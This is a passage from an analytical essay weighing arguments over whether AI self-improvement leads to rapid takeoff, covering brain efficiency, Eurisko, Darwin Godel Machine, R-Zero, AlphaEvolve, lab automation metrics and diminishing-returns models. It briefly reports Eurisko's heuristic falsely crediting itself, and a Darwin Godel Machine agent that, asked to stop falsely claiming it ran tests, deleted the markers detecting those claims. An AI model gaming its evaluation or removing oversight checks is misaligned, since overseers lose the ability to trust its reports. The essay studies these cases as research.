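Jacob Cannell argues that there is little room for a sudden jump because the brain is already close to the limits of efficiency. Part of his case is physical. To erase one bit of information, a conventional computer has to spend at least

E = kT ln 2

where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Yudkowsky claimed in 2021 that the brain falls short of the physical limits by a factor of about a million. Cannell says this misunderstands what a synapse, the connection between two neurons, has to do. It does something more like a multiplication than the flip of a switch, which necessarily takes much more energy, and the brain also has to pay for sending signals along its wiring.

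The other part of Cannell's case concerns learning. He estimates that a brain does between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations in its first thirty years. The upper end is close to the compute used for GPT-4. He had expected human-level AI to require training on about this scale, and he expects superintelligence to require far more. On this view, the brain has no hidden inefficiency for a clever program to remove, and an AI would need much more hardware to become much more capable.

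Critics replied that an AI doesn't have to be efficient if it can be large. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so the Colossus 2 data centre draws as much power as 47 million brains. Cannell answered with an example in which an AI needs ten chips and ten kilowatts to match one person. At that rate, Colossus 2 could run about 95,000 artificial people. That would be an extraordinary research staff, but adding more would mean building more data centres, which is much slower than the self-improvement in Yudkowsky's scenario.

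Cannell's physical argument also leaves open whether the brain performs the right operations. Most people need several minutes and a sheet of paper to multiply two ten-digit numbers, while a pocket calculator does it instantly using very little power. The brain may use each synapse about as efficiently as physics allows and still waste most of that activity on tasks that evolution did not prepare it for, which could include AI research. His estimate of the compute needed for learning is more relevant here. The success of large training runs supports it, but shows only that one method needs that much compute.

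Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies how AI might work like a brain, also starts from the brain but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In "Foom and Doom", a pair of essays from 2025, he argues that language models will not lead to superintelligence. He expects researchers to eventually discover a different method, similar to the learning algorithm of the human cortex. People can work out new subjects from little data, and their brains use very little power to do it, so he thinks a machine using this method would need only modest compute.

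Byrnes therefore expects something like the takeoff that Yudkowsky described, in which a small team builds the system without a giant data centre. He guesses that once the new method did anything impressive, superintelligence might be no more than thirty person-years of research away. Ordinary researchers could do that work, so the system would not have to rewrite itself.

Byrnes and Cannell could both be right that the brain is efficient, but they disagree about how far current AI falls short of it. A rough energy comparison suggests that some gap remains. If each of DeepSeek-V3's 2,048 chips drew 700 watts, training used about 1.9 million kilowatt-hours in 54 days, whereas a brain uses about 5,300 in thirty years. The model needed around 350 times as much energy, excluding cooling. It also learned far more facts than any person, so the comparison somewhat understates its efficiency.

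The main weakness in Byrnes's argument is that nobody has found the method. The brain shows that efficient general learning is possible, but not that a few researchers could work out how it happens, or that their first version would be nearly as efficient as the brain. The growth of training compute since 2012 isn't evidence against his argument, because he is predicting that a different method will replace the one that needed it. If somebody finds such a method, the data centres built for language models could run a very large number of copies without waiting for new chips.

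## Whether self-improving programs run out of steam

Even with plenty of hardware, a program that rewrites itself might stop finding improvements. When Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in 2008, AI researchers had been trying to build self-improving programs for half a century, and the programs had all stalled at a fairly low level. Many people in AI and cognitive science had concluded that no machine could improve itself without limit. They called the belief that one could the "bootstrap fallacy", after the impossible feat of lifting oneself by one's bootstraps.

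In *Self-improving AI* (2007), the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall set out the case for this view before arguing against it. In 1950 Alan Turing estimated that sixty programmers would need fifty years to write an adult mind by hand, so he suggested writing a child's mind and educating it. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, listed self-improvement among seven problems to study. By Hall's account, the programs that followed either learned from experience only within an area their designers had chosen, or were general but "learned" only when somebody programmed them.

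Two further arguments supported the sceptics. The first is that chimpanzees learn a lot but will never build even a chimp-level AI, and no individual human shows runaway self-improvement. The second is that any learner has to start with assumptions. A child who learns the word "dog" from three examples assumes that it names a kind of animal and not, say, anything on a lead. Strong assumptions speed up learning but narrow what can be learned, while weak ones make learning hopelessly slow. If no learner can escape this trade-off, there is a limit to what any usable learner can learn.

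Hall pointed out that people might build an AI as clever as themselves even if neither they nor the AI could go on improving indefinitely. Such an AI could still be formidable. He expected that ten years after the first one appeared, the same software would run a thousand times as fast on hardware of the same price and read an average book in a second.

### How Eurisko changed its own rules

The sceptics most often cited Douglas Lenat's programs, which Hall thought ironic because those programs had come closest to succeeding. The first, the Automated Mathematician (AM), represented mathematical ideas as short pieces of LISP code and made new ones by altering the code. Lenat explains in *EURISKO* that this worked because LISP is closely related to mathematics, so a small change to the code often produced a meaningful concept. AM then stopped making progress because it could not find new heuristics,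 or rules of thumb, for the fields it had opened up.

Lenat's remedy was to treat heuristics as one more subject for the program to explore. Lenat and Brown acknowledge in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that this was much harder than Lenat had expected. When the program made small changes to the code of a useful heuristic, the result was nearly always useless or worse.

Eurisko, AM's successor, had a better notation. It stored every concept as a list of labelled entries called slots. A heuristic had separate slots for its conditions, its actions, its record of success and its "worth", a number from 0 to 1,000. Changing one slot usually gave a heuristic that still made sense. Because heuristics were themselves concepts, Eurisko could also apply them to one another. It repeatedly chose a topic and a task within it, ran the relevant heuristics, recorded what happened and adjusted the worth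 of whatever it had used.

Eurisko's best-known success was in a tournament of the war game Traveller, in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Each ship has about 50 adjustable features with roughly ten settings each, so there are around 10⁵⁰ possible designs. Lenat gave Eurisko the game's rules and a conventional starting fleet of about twenty large ships. It altered the fleet, simulated battles between the versions, and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules. One of these was to choose values just short of the extreme. The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. In the first exchange of fire, a typical opponent destroyed about 15 of Eurisko's ships and lost five of their own twenty. After four exchanges, the opponent had one ship left and Eurisko had 46.

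Eurisko won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and it won again in 1982 with a very different fleet. The changes made many of its specific designs illegal or useless, but most of the general rules it had learned for playing the game still worked.

Eurisko had also exploited loopholes. Under the 1981 rules, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. A hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. The forum post *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* suggests that the victory may reveal more about Traveller than about Eurisko, since any program that simulated enough battles might have found a winning fleet. This fits fairly well with Lenat's description, in which the fleets' designs decided most battles and few people had explored the possible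 designs.

He also did much of the work himself. He added 146 concepts by hand to describe the game, and he checked the results about every twelve hours during 1,300 hours of computing, removing bad heuristics and rewarding good ones. He gave himself about 60 percent of the credit for winning and the program about 40 percent, and said that neither could have won alone.

Eurisko had some success elsewhere. Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons report in *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures* that it produced some novel designs for three-dimensional electronic devices. In mathematics, it considered about a thousand new concepts in 500 hours and found 200 interesting ones, including 11 valuable heuristics. One was that if a program will use an inverse function even once, it should usually look for a fast way to compute that function. But Eurisko found no powerful new heuristics specific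 to set theory or number theory.

Eurisko could improve the rules it worked with but not the control program that ran them, and this failure is more relevant to seed AI. Lenat had stored the control program among Eurisko's concepts so that Eurisko could modify it, but the modifications always caused bugs. He blamed Eurisko's poor grasp of programming and of how learning works.

Eurisko also found ways to appear better without improving. Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg describe a heuristic that entered its own name as the creator of other useful heuristics, which made Eurisko use it more often. They add that each new subject required many new concepts and starting heuristics, which Cyc was meant to supply.

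### Hall's answer to the sceptics

Hall thought the sceptics had generalised from brains and programs that were below a threshold. He suggested that a learner above it might be able to keep improving without limit, and evolution seemed to be an example. Like AM, evolution searches by trying variations on what it has already built, and each new structure makes more variations possible. The sceptics' reasoning implies that evolution should have stalled at single-celled life, but it didn't, so it must have some way of keeping the search manageable.

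Hall found science a more convincing example. An individual scientist has limited memory and time, and may cling to a mistaken theory for life. The scientific community can escape the mistake because somebody else tries a different assumption, as Alfred Wegener did when he proposed that continents move. Hall saw no upper limit to what science could learn. He argued that if people could build one machine with human-level intelligence, they could build a community of them, which would have no upper limit on what it could learn either.

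This is a good answer to the claim that unlimited improvement is impossible, but it is little help in estimating speed. Hall concluded that any takeoff would be slower than people imagined, because it would require many machines at the level of research scientists. He expected the first human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", since automatic programming was one of the least developed parts of AI. Language models instead became useful programmers while still lacking many ordinary human abilities, which removes one of his reasons for expecting a delay.

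A community of machines is also easier to assemble than Hall suggested, because a company that has trained one capable model can run thousands of copies. But the copies may all make the same mistakes, whereas scientists correct wrong theories partly because they think differently from one another. Developers can give copies different instructions and information, but nobody knows whether that would lead one of them to challenge an accepted theory as Wegener did.

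### Yampolskiy's survey of limits

In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, collected arguments that self-improvement must stop. He distinguished weak from strong self-improvement much as Yudkowsky did, and knew of no working example of the strong, or recursive, kind at the time.

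He illustrates convergence with a compiler, a program that translates human-written code into machine instructions. An optimising compiler can process its own source code. It might become 20 per cent faster the first time and 3 per cent faster the second, then stop improving after a few more rounds. The compiler optimises faster, but it still uses the same optimisation methods.

Some of the limits Yampolskiy lists are real but distant. Physics restricts how much calculation a given amount of matter and energy can do, for example, and once someone has solved checkers completely, no greater intelligence can play it better. He accepts that AI is probably very far from the physical limits.

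A more interesting argument comes from the AI researcher Matt Mahoney. Suppose a program P₁ writes P₂, which writes P₃, and so on, with no outside information. Anyone who has P₁ and the number *n* can reproduce Pₙ by running the sequence. The length K of the shortest description of the program therefore satisfies

K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + O(log *n*)

where O(log *n*) means an amount that grows no faster than a multiple of log *n*. Writing down the number one million takes about 20 binary digits, so even a million rounds of rewriting could add very little information in this sense.

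But a program can still gain a lot of ability within this bound. The rules of Go fit on a page, but a program that has worked out from them how to play well is far more useful than the rules alone. The bound also doesn't apply to a system that reads new text or runs experiments, because such a system receives information from outside.

Yampolskiy also sketches a proof that a program can never change itself to solve a problem it could not solve before. If it did, the change would count as part of its solution, so it could have solved the problem all along. By this reasoning, a child who cannot read can never learn to read. The argument only redefines "able to solve" to include anything the program might learn to solve.

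His practical obstacles seem more serious. A change can make a program better at chess and worse at poker, so the program needs a way to weigh one ability against another. Someone also has to test a successor that may be cleverer than its tester. Small errors that cause no immediate harm are hard to notice and may accumulate over many versions. These problems make it hard to know whether a change is an improvement, and they still apply to AI built with deep learning.

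### Programs that rewrite their own tools

People now use "self-improvement" to describe at least four processes: a program editing the software around a fixed model, a model producing its own training data, AI optimising the code or chips that developers use to train AI, and AI agents doing research. Few resemble Eurisko, and some do not form a loop.

The Darwin Gödel Machine edits its own scaffolding, the ordinary program that gives a language model tools, instructions and a way to act on files. Its name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are almost never available, so Jenny Zhang and colleagues replaced them with tests in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025).

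The process begins with one simple coding agent. The agent looks at records of its failures, then proposes and makes a change to its own code. The researchers test the new version on programming problems and, if it still works, add it to an archive. They favour versions that score well and have few descendants, but they choose the parents of later versions from the whole archive, so a version with a mediocre score can still lead to a good one.

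Over 80 rounds, the agents' success rate rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The agents gave themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and learned to try several solutions and choose among them. When the original agent made all the changes, the final SWE-bench score was only about 39 per cent, which suggests that some of the gains made the agent better at improving itself. When the researchers kept no archive and built only on the latest version, the process stalled at about 23 per cent.

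Testing whether a program is good at making a successor could go on forever, because each successor would also have to be tested on the successor it makes. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by using ordinary programming as a proxy. Editing one's own tools is a programming task, so an agent that gets better at fixing other people's software should also get better at editing itself. This proxy seems reasonable for tools, but it would be less reliable for research ideas.

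The run took about two weeks and cost around 22,000 dollars. It ended without showing where the gains would stop, but a ceiling seems likely because the language model's weights never changed. The final agent was about as good as the best human-designed open-source agents, so it had mostly caught up with known methods. Something like Eurisko's self-crediting heuristic also appeared. When the researchers asked one agent to stop falsely claiming that it had run tests, it removed the markers they were using to detect those claims.

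### Models that write their own exercises

R-Zero, which Chengsong Huang and colleagues describe in a 2025 paper of that name, changes a model's weights without any problems written by people. The researchers make two copies of a language model. One, the Challenger, writes mathematics problems. The other, the Solver, answers each problem several times, and the researchers treat its most common answer as correct. If a fraction *p* of its answers agree with that one, the Challenger's reward is essentially

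*r* = 1 − 2·|*p* − ½|

The reward is highest when *p* is one-half, so the Challenger learns to write problems at the edge of the Solver's ability. The Solver then trains on them, and the process repeats.

With a four-billion-weight model, the average score on a set of mathematics tests rose from 42.6 to about 48 in the first round, then to only 49.1 by the third. Part of the reason is that as the problems got harder, the Solver's most common answer was correct less often (down from 79 to 63 per cent of the time over the three rounds), so the model was increasingly training on its own mistakes.

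Some critics think self-improving programs always run out of steam. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) claims that every experimental test of recursive self-improvement has produced modest gains for one or two cycles and then a plateau. R-Zero fits this description, but the Darwin Gödel Machine kept finding improvements for much longer. El Louadi also cites shrinking annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models, while spending on AI rose. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because the best models were already close to the maximum score.

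A program can also improve much more by training on its own attempts when there is a reliable way to check its answers, as there was for R1-Zero and AlphaGo Zero. R-Zero could check its answers only by whether they agreed with one another, and that agreement becomes less informative as the problems become more useful for training.

### AI that speeds up its own training

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves algorithms that a computer can score. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluation function, and Google's Gemini proposes changes to the code. The system runs each version, keeps the promising ones and gives Gemini some of them as a basis for further changes.

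Alexander Novikov and colleagues report in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) that their system found a new rule for assigning jobs to Google's machines, which recovered on average 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also simplified a circuit for a future AI chip and found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best general method, which dated from 1969.

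It also helped to train the models it runs on. It made a matrix-multiplication routine used in training Gemini 23 per cent faster on average, and this cut the total training time by 1 per cent. If the routine took a fraction *f* of the time, the saving is

*f* · (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 0.19·*f*

A saving of 1 per cent therefore implies that the routine took only about 5 per cent of the training time, which shows how a large improvement to one component can have only a small effect on the whole.

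Gemini helped to make its own training faster, so this was a real loop, but a weak one. If each generation of models made training another 1 per cent faster, doubling the speed would take about 70 generations. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say the feedback takes months. They don't report gains over successive generations, so their results can't show whether the gains level off. But the engineers had already worked hard on this code, so even a small gain was worth having at Google's scale.

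### Agents that do whole research projects

The AI Scientist-v2, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, tries to automate a whole research project, from proposing a hypothesis to writing and running the experiments and producing a paper. In 2025 Yutaro Yamada and colleagues submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' knowledge. One paper, which reported that a proposed training technique did not help, got scores high enough for acceptance. The researchers withdrew it, as they had agreed.

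This was a considerable advance on Eurisko, which needed a person to weed out bad ideas every day. But workshops accept a much larger share of papers than the main conference does, and the researchers had chosen which three papers to submit. The results show that a program can carry out the steps of a research project without a person in between, at least when the standard is low. They can't show whether self-improvement would level off, because the system did not use its findings to build a better version of itself.

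### What the laboratories report

By 2026 researchers had begun to treat recursive self-improvement as an ordinary subject. The magazine Foom reported that more than 500 people were expected at a workshop on it at a major conference that April, although one of the workshop's organisers described the field as "at an early stage". The strongest evidence of progress comes from AI companies, which measure their own work and benefit from looking advanced.

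In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's shared software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure does not measure how much research time this saved, since people still choose what to build and check the results.

Anthropic also tests how much a model can speed up the code that trains a small language model. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times with a 2025 model to about 52 times with a 2026 model. The company estimates that a person would need four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast, so the task takes skill. But Anthropic cannot train its own large models 52 times as fast, because its engineers have already optimised the code that trains them. AlphaEvolve's 1 per cent saving on Gemini, though from an earlier system, better indicates how much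 improvement is left in code that experts have already optimised.

A third measure, the R&D Automation Index, covers more than programming. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means that Claude takes the main role under human supervision. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings, so an error in their judgement could affect both the work and the measurement of it. Still, such a large and rapid increase is hard to explain by rating errors alone.

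OpenAI made a similar announcement that month in *Research acceleration* (2026), saying it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and set the priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

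None of these figures measures how fast AI is improving. Anthropic has not found a sustained doubling in its own pace of progress, despite the sharp rise in automation. This is less surprising because much of research is not coding. If writing code took 30 per cent of the time and AI reduced that to nothing, research would go only about 1.4 times as fast.

Yampolskiy's 2015 term for this is indirect self-improvement, in which people and AI systems build the next system together. He doubted that it counted as self-improvement while the people stayed the same. People still hadn't changed by 2026, but they were doing a shrinking share of the work.

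### What outside measurements can show

METR measures the length of task a model can complete. Its researchers estimate how long skilled people take over each task, mostly in software, and then record how often a model succeeds. For a task that takes a person time *t*, they fit a curve of the form

P(success) = σ(β · (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))

where σ is the S-shaped function used in the Epoch Capabilities Index, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's "50 per cent time horizon" is *h*, the length at which it succeeds half the time.

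| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

*Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR published in January 2026, found that the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. A correction in March reduced the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent, and later estimates put the doubling time at about four months. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure for Mythos Preview is only a lower limit. The data can't show whether the trend has since continued, sped up or slowed.

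A long horizon also doesn't mean that a model can work unsupervised for that long. If β is 0.6, a model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about two and a half hours. METR's tasks have clear goals, and software can usually score them, but a research project may have neither advantage. Self-improvement may not have caused the rise in time horizons, since companies were also buying many more chips.

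Kirgis and colleagues tested something closer to real research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July 2026. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers, so the agents could not have read the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors judged the results and rejected both. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was similar.

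Two projects are too few to estimate a reliable success rate, the authors knew whose work they were comparing with their own, and stronger models have appeared since. Still, the result fits the other evidence well. Agents can carry out experiments that would have taken a person weeks to program, but they are much less reliable at producing findings that experts accept.

### Deciding what counts as an improvement

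AI researchers expected something like this before most of the 2026 evidence appeared. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits in August and September 2025. Fifteen distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two said the real difficulty was validation, because a model can easily generate ideas but has trouble telling which are good. One doctoral student added that even experts with decades of experience often can't recognise an important idea in advance.

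Only one or two of the 25 dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement altogether. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Eleven people mentioned compute as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. One company researcher described a "bootstrapping level", which a model reaches when it can evaluate and rank its own answers. He thought the shortage of human time would no longer hold back progress beyond that point.

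Field and colleagues invited 182 people and did not choose them at random, so the numbers should not be generalized to the whole field. Academics and company researchers also have different incentives. Some academics said colleagues might think they were cranks for discussing an intelligence explosion, and some sceptics said companies exaggerate to please investors. But the company researchers had seen several confident predictions of a plateau fail, which is a sensible reason to doubt the next one.

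The idea of a bootstrapping level helps explain why so many earlier programs stalled. Eurisko depended on Lenat to remove bad heuristics each morning. R-Zero slowed as its own answers became less reliable, and the Darwin Gödel Machine needed a fixed set of programming problems. Kirgis and colleagues' agents could do the engineering but did not produce results that satisfied the original authors. In each case, producing new candidates was easier than recognising the good ones.

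The bootstrap fallacy was therefore a good generalisation about programs that have to improve themselves with fixed knowledge and no reliable judge, and it still describes many of them. As Hall said, it was much too strong as a claim about every possible machine, and nobody has found a convincing proof of a low ceiling on self-improvement. Deep learning also shifted the claim's subject to AI as a whole, which has not run out of steam because people keep supplying new data, chips and ideas, and AI now does a growing share of the work of using them.

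No public evidence yet shows an AI system producing several generations of substantially better successors without people choosing the goals or judging the results. A sceptic can therefore fairly say that the old dictum that self-improving programs run out of steam still has no counterexample. But the sceptics of 2007 would not have expected an AI system to write most of the code at the company that builds it. They also had no reason to think that a program could lead a quarter of the research on its own successors, as the company estimates its system does.

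## Whether each improvement makes the next one harder

The objection from diminishing returns is that a self-improving system could keep improving and still never take off, if each improvement took longer to find than the one before. This directly challenges the premise that each gain makes the next one easy enough to keep growth accelerating. Both sides can state this objection with a single number, which they can't do for most of the others.

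### Szabo's S-curves

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist and legal scholar, gave an early version of this argument in a blog essay of January 2011. He accepted that computers had helped to improve computers since the first compilers and circuit-design programs, and that the growth might look exponential, or faster, for a time. But he expected every such curve to level off into an S-curve. Under known physics, the amount of information processing depends on the number of particles within reach, and even a civilisation that spread outwards at the speed of light could increase that number only as the cube of the time elapsed. Under cubic growth, each doubling takes about 26 per cent longer than the last.

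That is true, but it constrains only a civilisation that has already used up its solar system. It gives no reason to expect the next millionfold improvement to be difficult.

Szabo's remarks about learning programs are more useful. In his work with evolutionary algorithms, he found that they do well while there are easy patterns to pick up, then improve more and more slowly. They also learn only what their simulation of the world gets right. He thought it useless to evolve better evolutionary programs by the same method, because nobody can score a candidate program without running it. Deep learning has much the same problem. Developers can be sure that a new training method is better only by training a model with it, although scaling laws let them learn something from smaller runs.

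### Naam's squared difficulty

In 2014, the science fiction and technology writer Ramez Naam quantified the objection in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, using chemistry as his example. Chemists had trillions of times more computing power per dollar than in the 1950s, yet they still could not exactly simulate any molecule with more than a few electrons. Even the fastest approximate methods needed four times the work to simulate a molecule twice as large. If designing minds is like that, he argued, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor 40 per cent more intelligent than itself. That successor would manage only a 19 per cent improvement, and all the later improvements combined would at most double the first AI's intelligence.

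One of his readers, Paul Baumbart, had worked through cases like this in a spreadsheet. Suppose a team of intelligence 1 can build an AI of intelligence 2, and building a mind of intelligence *y* takes *y*² units of work. The team then does 4 units of work in a round, so a mind of intelligence *x* does 4*x*, and its successor has intelligence

*y* = √(4*x*) = 2√*x*

The series starts at 2 and continues 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on towards 4. A mind at level 4 has just enough ability to design another mind at level 4.

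(The first version of the essay, which Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, quotes, had the AI designing a mind only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. That can't be the best it could do, since a program can at least copy itself.)

The ceiling comes from assuming that every mind in the series has the same time and hardware, and that each starts the design from nothing. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, disputes the first assumption because a capable AI would presumably get more computers. The second seems to be mere convention, since researchers normally start from earlier work. If each mind instead adds its 4*x* units to the work already done, the levels run 2, 3.5, 5.1, 6.8, and keep rising by a little under 2 a round. Squared difficulty then leads to steady growth with no ceiling. Naam was still right that his example doesn't lead to a takeoff, because each doubling takes about twice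 as long as the one before.

AI research may not resemble the example. Gwern points out that the difficulty of solving a problem exactly is a poor guide to the difficulty of solving it well enough. Finding the shortest route through a long list of cities is notoriously hard, yet researchers have found a tour of 1,904,711 places that is at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest possible. Naam offered protein folding as a problem that had stayed hard, but in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved it by learning to predict the shapes of most proteins without simulating how they fold.

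He had a better argument from business. Intel employs tens of thousands of people to design chips, with the help of computers that run on the chips they designed earlier. This is a feedback loop of the kind that seed AI needed, and it produced a steady series of doublings, impressive in itself, with no sign of a takeoff. (He also thought companies had little incentive to work on strong AI at all, which has turned out badly wrong.)

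### Effort divided by resistance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the question a compact form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He wrote that intelligence *I* grows at a rate equal to the effort that goes into improving it, which he called optimisation power, divided by the system's resistance to improvement, which he called recalcitrance:

d*I*/d*t* = *O* / *R*

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall 2015) showed that the pace of growth depends heavily on the denominator, *R*. In its model, the system contributes effort in proportion to its intelligence and its human developers add a fixed amount, so *O* = α*I* + β. If *R* is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If *R* instead rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear, because a system ten times as capable puts in ten times the effort but meets ten times the resistance, and so advances no faster than before.

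To find out which case is realistic, Benthall looked at prediction, an ability that any intelligent system needs. A system can make its calculations more accurate until they are exact, and faster until it reaches the limit of its hardware. It can't intelligently improve its starting assumptions without learning from data, which have to come from outside the system. He concluded that a system could not get very far just by rewriting its algorithms.

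However, the existence of a limit doesn't show that anyone is near it. No practical system comes close to ideal predictions from its data, and developers of language models have cut the compute they need by a factor of thousands since 2012 without reaching a minimum. Benthall himself said the argument was not decisive, and it is most useful for showing that Bostrom's conclusion was built into his assumption about *R*.

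### Proportional gains

Chalmers's proportionality thesis is an assumption of the same sort. It holds that gains in intelligence always bring equally large gains in skill at designing intelligent machines. If every AI is 10 per cent better at design than its maker, 73 generations produce a thousandfold improvement. That takes 36 years if a generation lasts six months and less than 17 months if it lasts a week, so the thesis yields an explosion only with a further assumption about how long each generation takes.

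Chalmers suggested that fairly small differences in ability can lead to large differences in what people design. His example was the difference between Alan Turing, who designed a computer, and an average person, who designs nothing of importance.

Yudkowsky argued at greater length in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He identified the unknown quantity as the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra thinking power a mind gains by using its thinking to build better minds or faster hardware. Besides citing hominid evolution, he replied that the evidence for diminishing returns in science and technology all comes from researchers whose brains never changed. Society could only add more people, which he considered a much poorer way of adding thought than making a brain bigger or faster. He asked whether minds running a million times as fast as ours would still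 need eighteen months to produce the next generation of chips. Such minds would experience as much time as passed between Socrates's birth and Turing's death in about 21 of our hours.

They presumably would not, although they would still have to wait for somebody to build the factory. Yudkowsky did not claim to know the returns. He proposed that each side write down its curve for those returns, so that people could check which curves the historical record had already ruled out.

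The most careful philosophical critique came later, in Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis*, which grants for the sake of argument that machines may reach human-level intelligence and attacks only the claim about growth. Thorstad objects that the Turing example comes from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, so it can't show that high returns would last through many rounds of improvement. He also objects that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without designing any computers, so the example conflates intelligence with skill at design. Both objections seem right, and they seem to leave Chalmers with no evidence for the thesis as a general law.

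Thorstad responds similarly to Bostrom's case for low recalcitrance. For example, Bostrom suggested that an AI trained on a small collection of text might improve quickly by reading the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad finds this improvement believable, but says that people already have the Library of Congress and it has helped them only to a limited extent.

In his main positive argument, he compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easy fish are caught first. For every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. He adds that accelerating growth tends to stop accelerating. In 1960 a team of scientists fitted a hyperbola to the history of world population, and the curve rose to infinity in 2026. It fit the past data well, but population growth slowed long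 before 2026.

He also argues that performance rises much more slowly than the resources behind it. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that chess ratings are logarithmic, which makes this evidence weaker than it looks. Each 400 points represents a tenfold change in the odds of winning, so if a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating rises linearly while its odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially. Nobody has shown which kind of measure is right for intelligence.

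### How returns set the pace

Economists have a way of making the fishing pond exact. Let *S* be the level of software, measured by how much useful work AI can do on a given set of chips, and let *R* be all the research anyone has done so far. The returns to research, *r*, are the number of times *S* doubles for each doubling of *R*. In suitable units,

*S* = *R*^*r*

Now suppose AI takes over the research, and the chips stay the same. The amount of research done each month is then proportional to *S*. For *S* to double, *R* has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the doubling before it. The artificial workforce doing that research is twice as productive as it was. Each doubling therefore takes

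2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. The table starts from a first doubling of 12 months, and its last column gives the time for ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold.

| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | First four doublings, in months | Thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | twice as long | 12, 24, 48, 96 | about 1,000 years |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 12, 14.3, 17, 20.2 | 25 years |
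| 1 | the same | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 1.4 | 18% shorter | 12, 9.8, 8.1, 6.6 | 4.8 years |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 3.3 years |

When *r* is 2, the doublings shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a limited time:

12 / (1 − 2^(−1/2)) ≈ 41 months

The older arguments correspond to particular values of *r*. Recalcitrance that rises in proportion to intelligence gives *r* = 0.5, as does squared difficulty if researchers keep their earlier work. Constant recalcitrance gives *r* = 1. *The AI explosion might never happen* explains that people on the forum LessWrong and elsewhere call the outcome above *r* = 1 a "software singularity" and the outcome below it a "software fizzle".

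The model also shows that the two sides agree more than they seem to. Even when *r* is 2, ideas get harder to find, since each doubling needs 41 per cent more research than the last. The outcome depends on whether the difficulty rises faster than the workforce improves, so the fishing pond analogy is not an argument against an intelligence explosion without an estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find.

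Thorstad's own main example, Moore's law, illustrates this. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but only because the industry kept adding researchers as research productivity fell eighteenfold. Research effort therefore doubled a little over four times, while the number of transistors doubled about 21 times. This gives chip research an *r* of roughly 5, far above the threshold, even though ideas were getting much harder to find.

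Yudkowsky's answer to the Moore's law argument is that Intel's loop did not take off because its chips improved the engineers' tools but not the engineers, whose numbers grew at the ordinary pace of hiring. This seems correct, but it doesn't follow that automating chip research would have produced an explosion, since new chips also need new factories.

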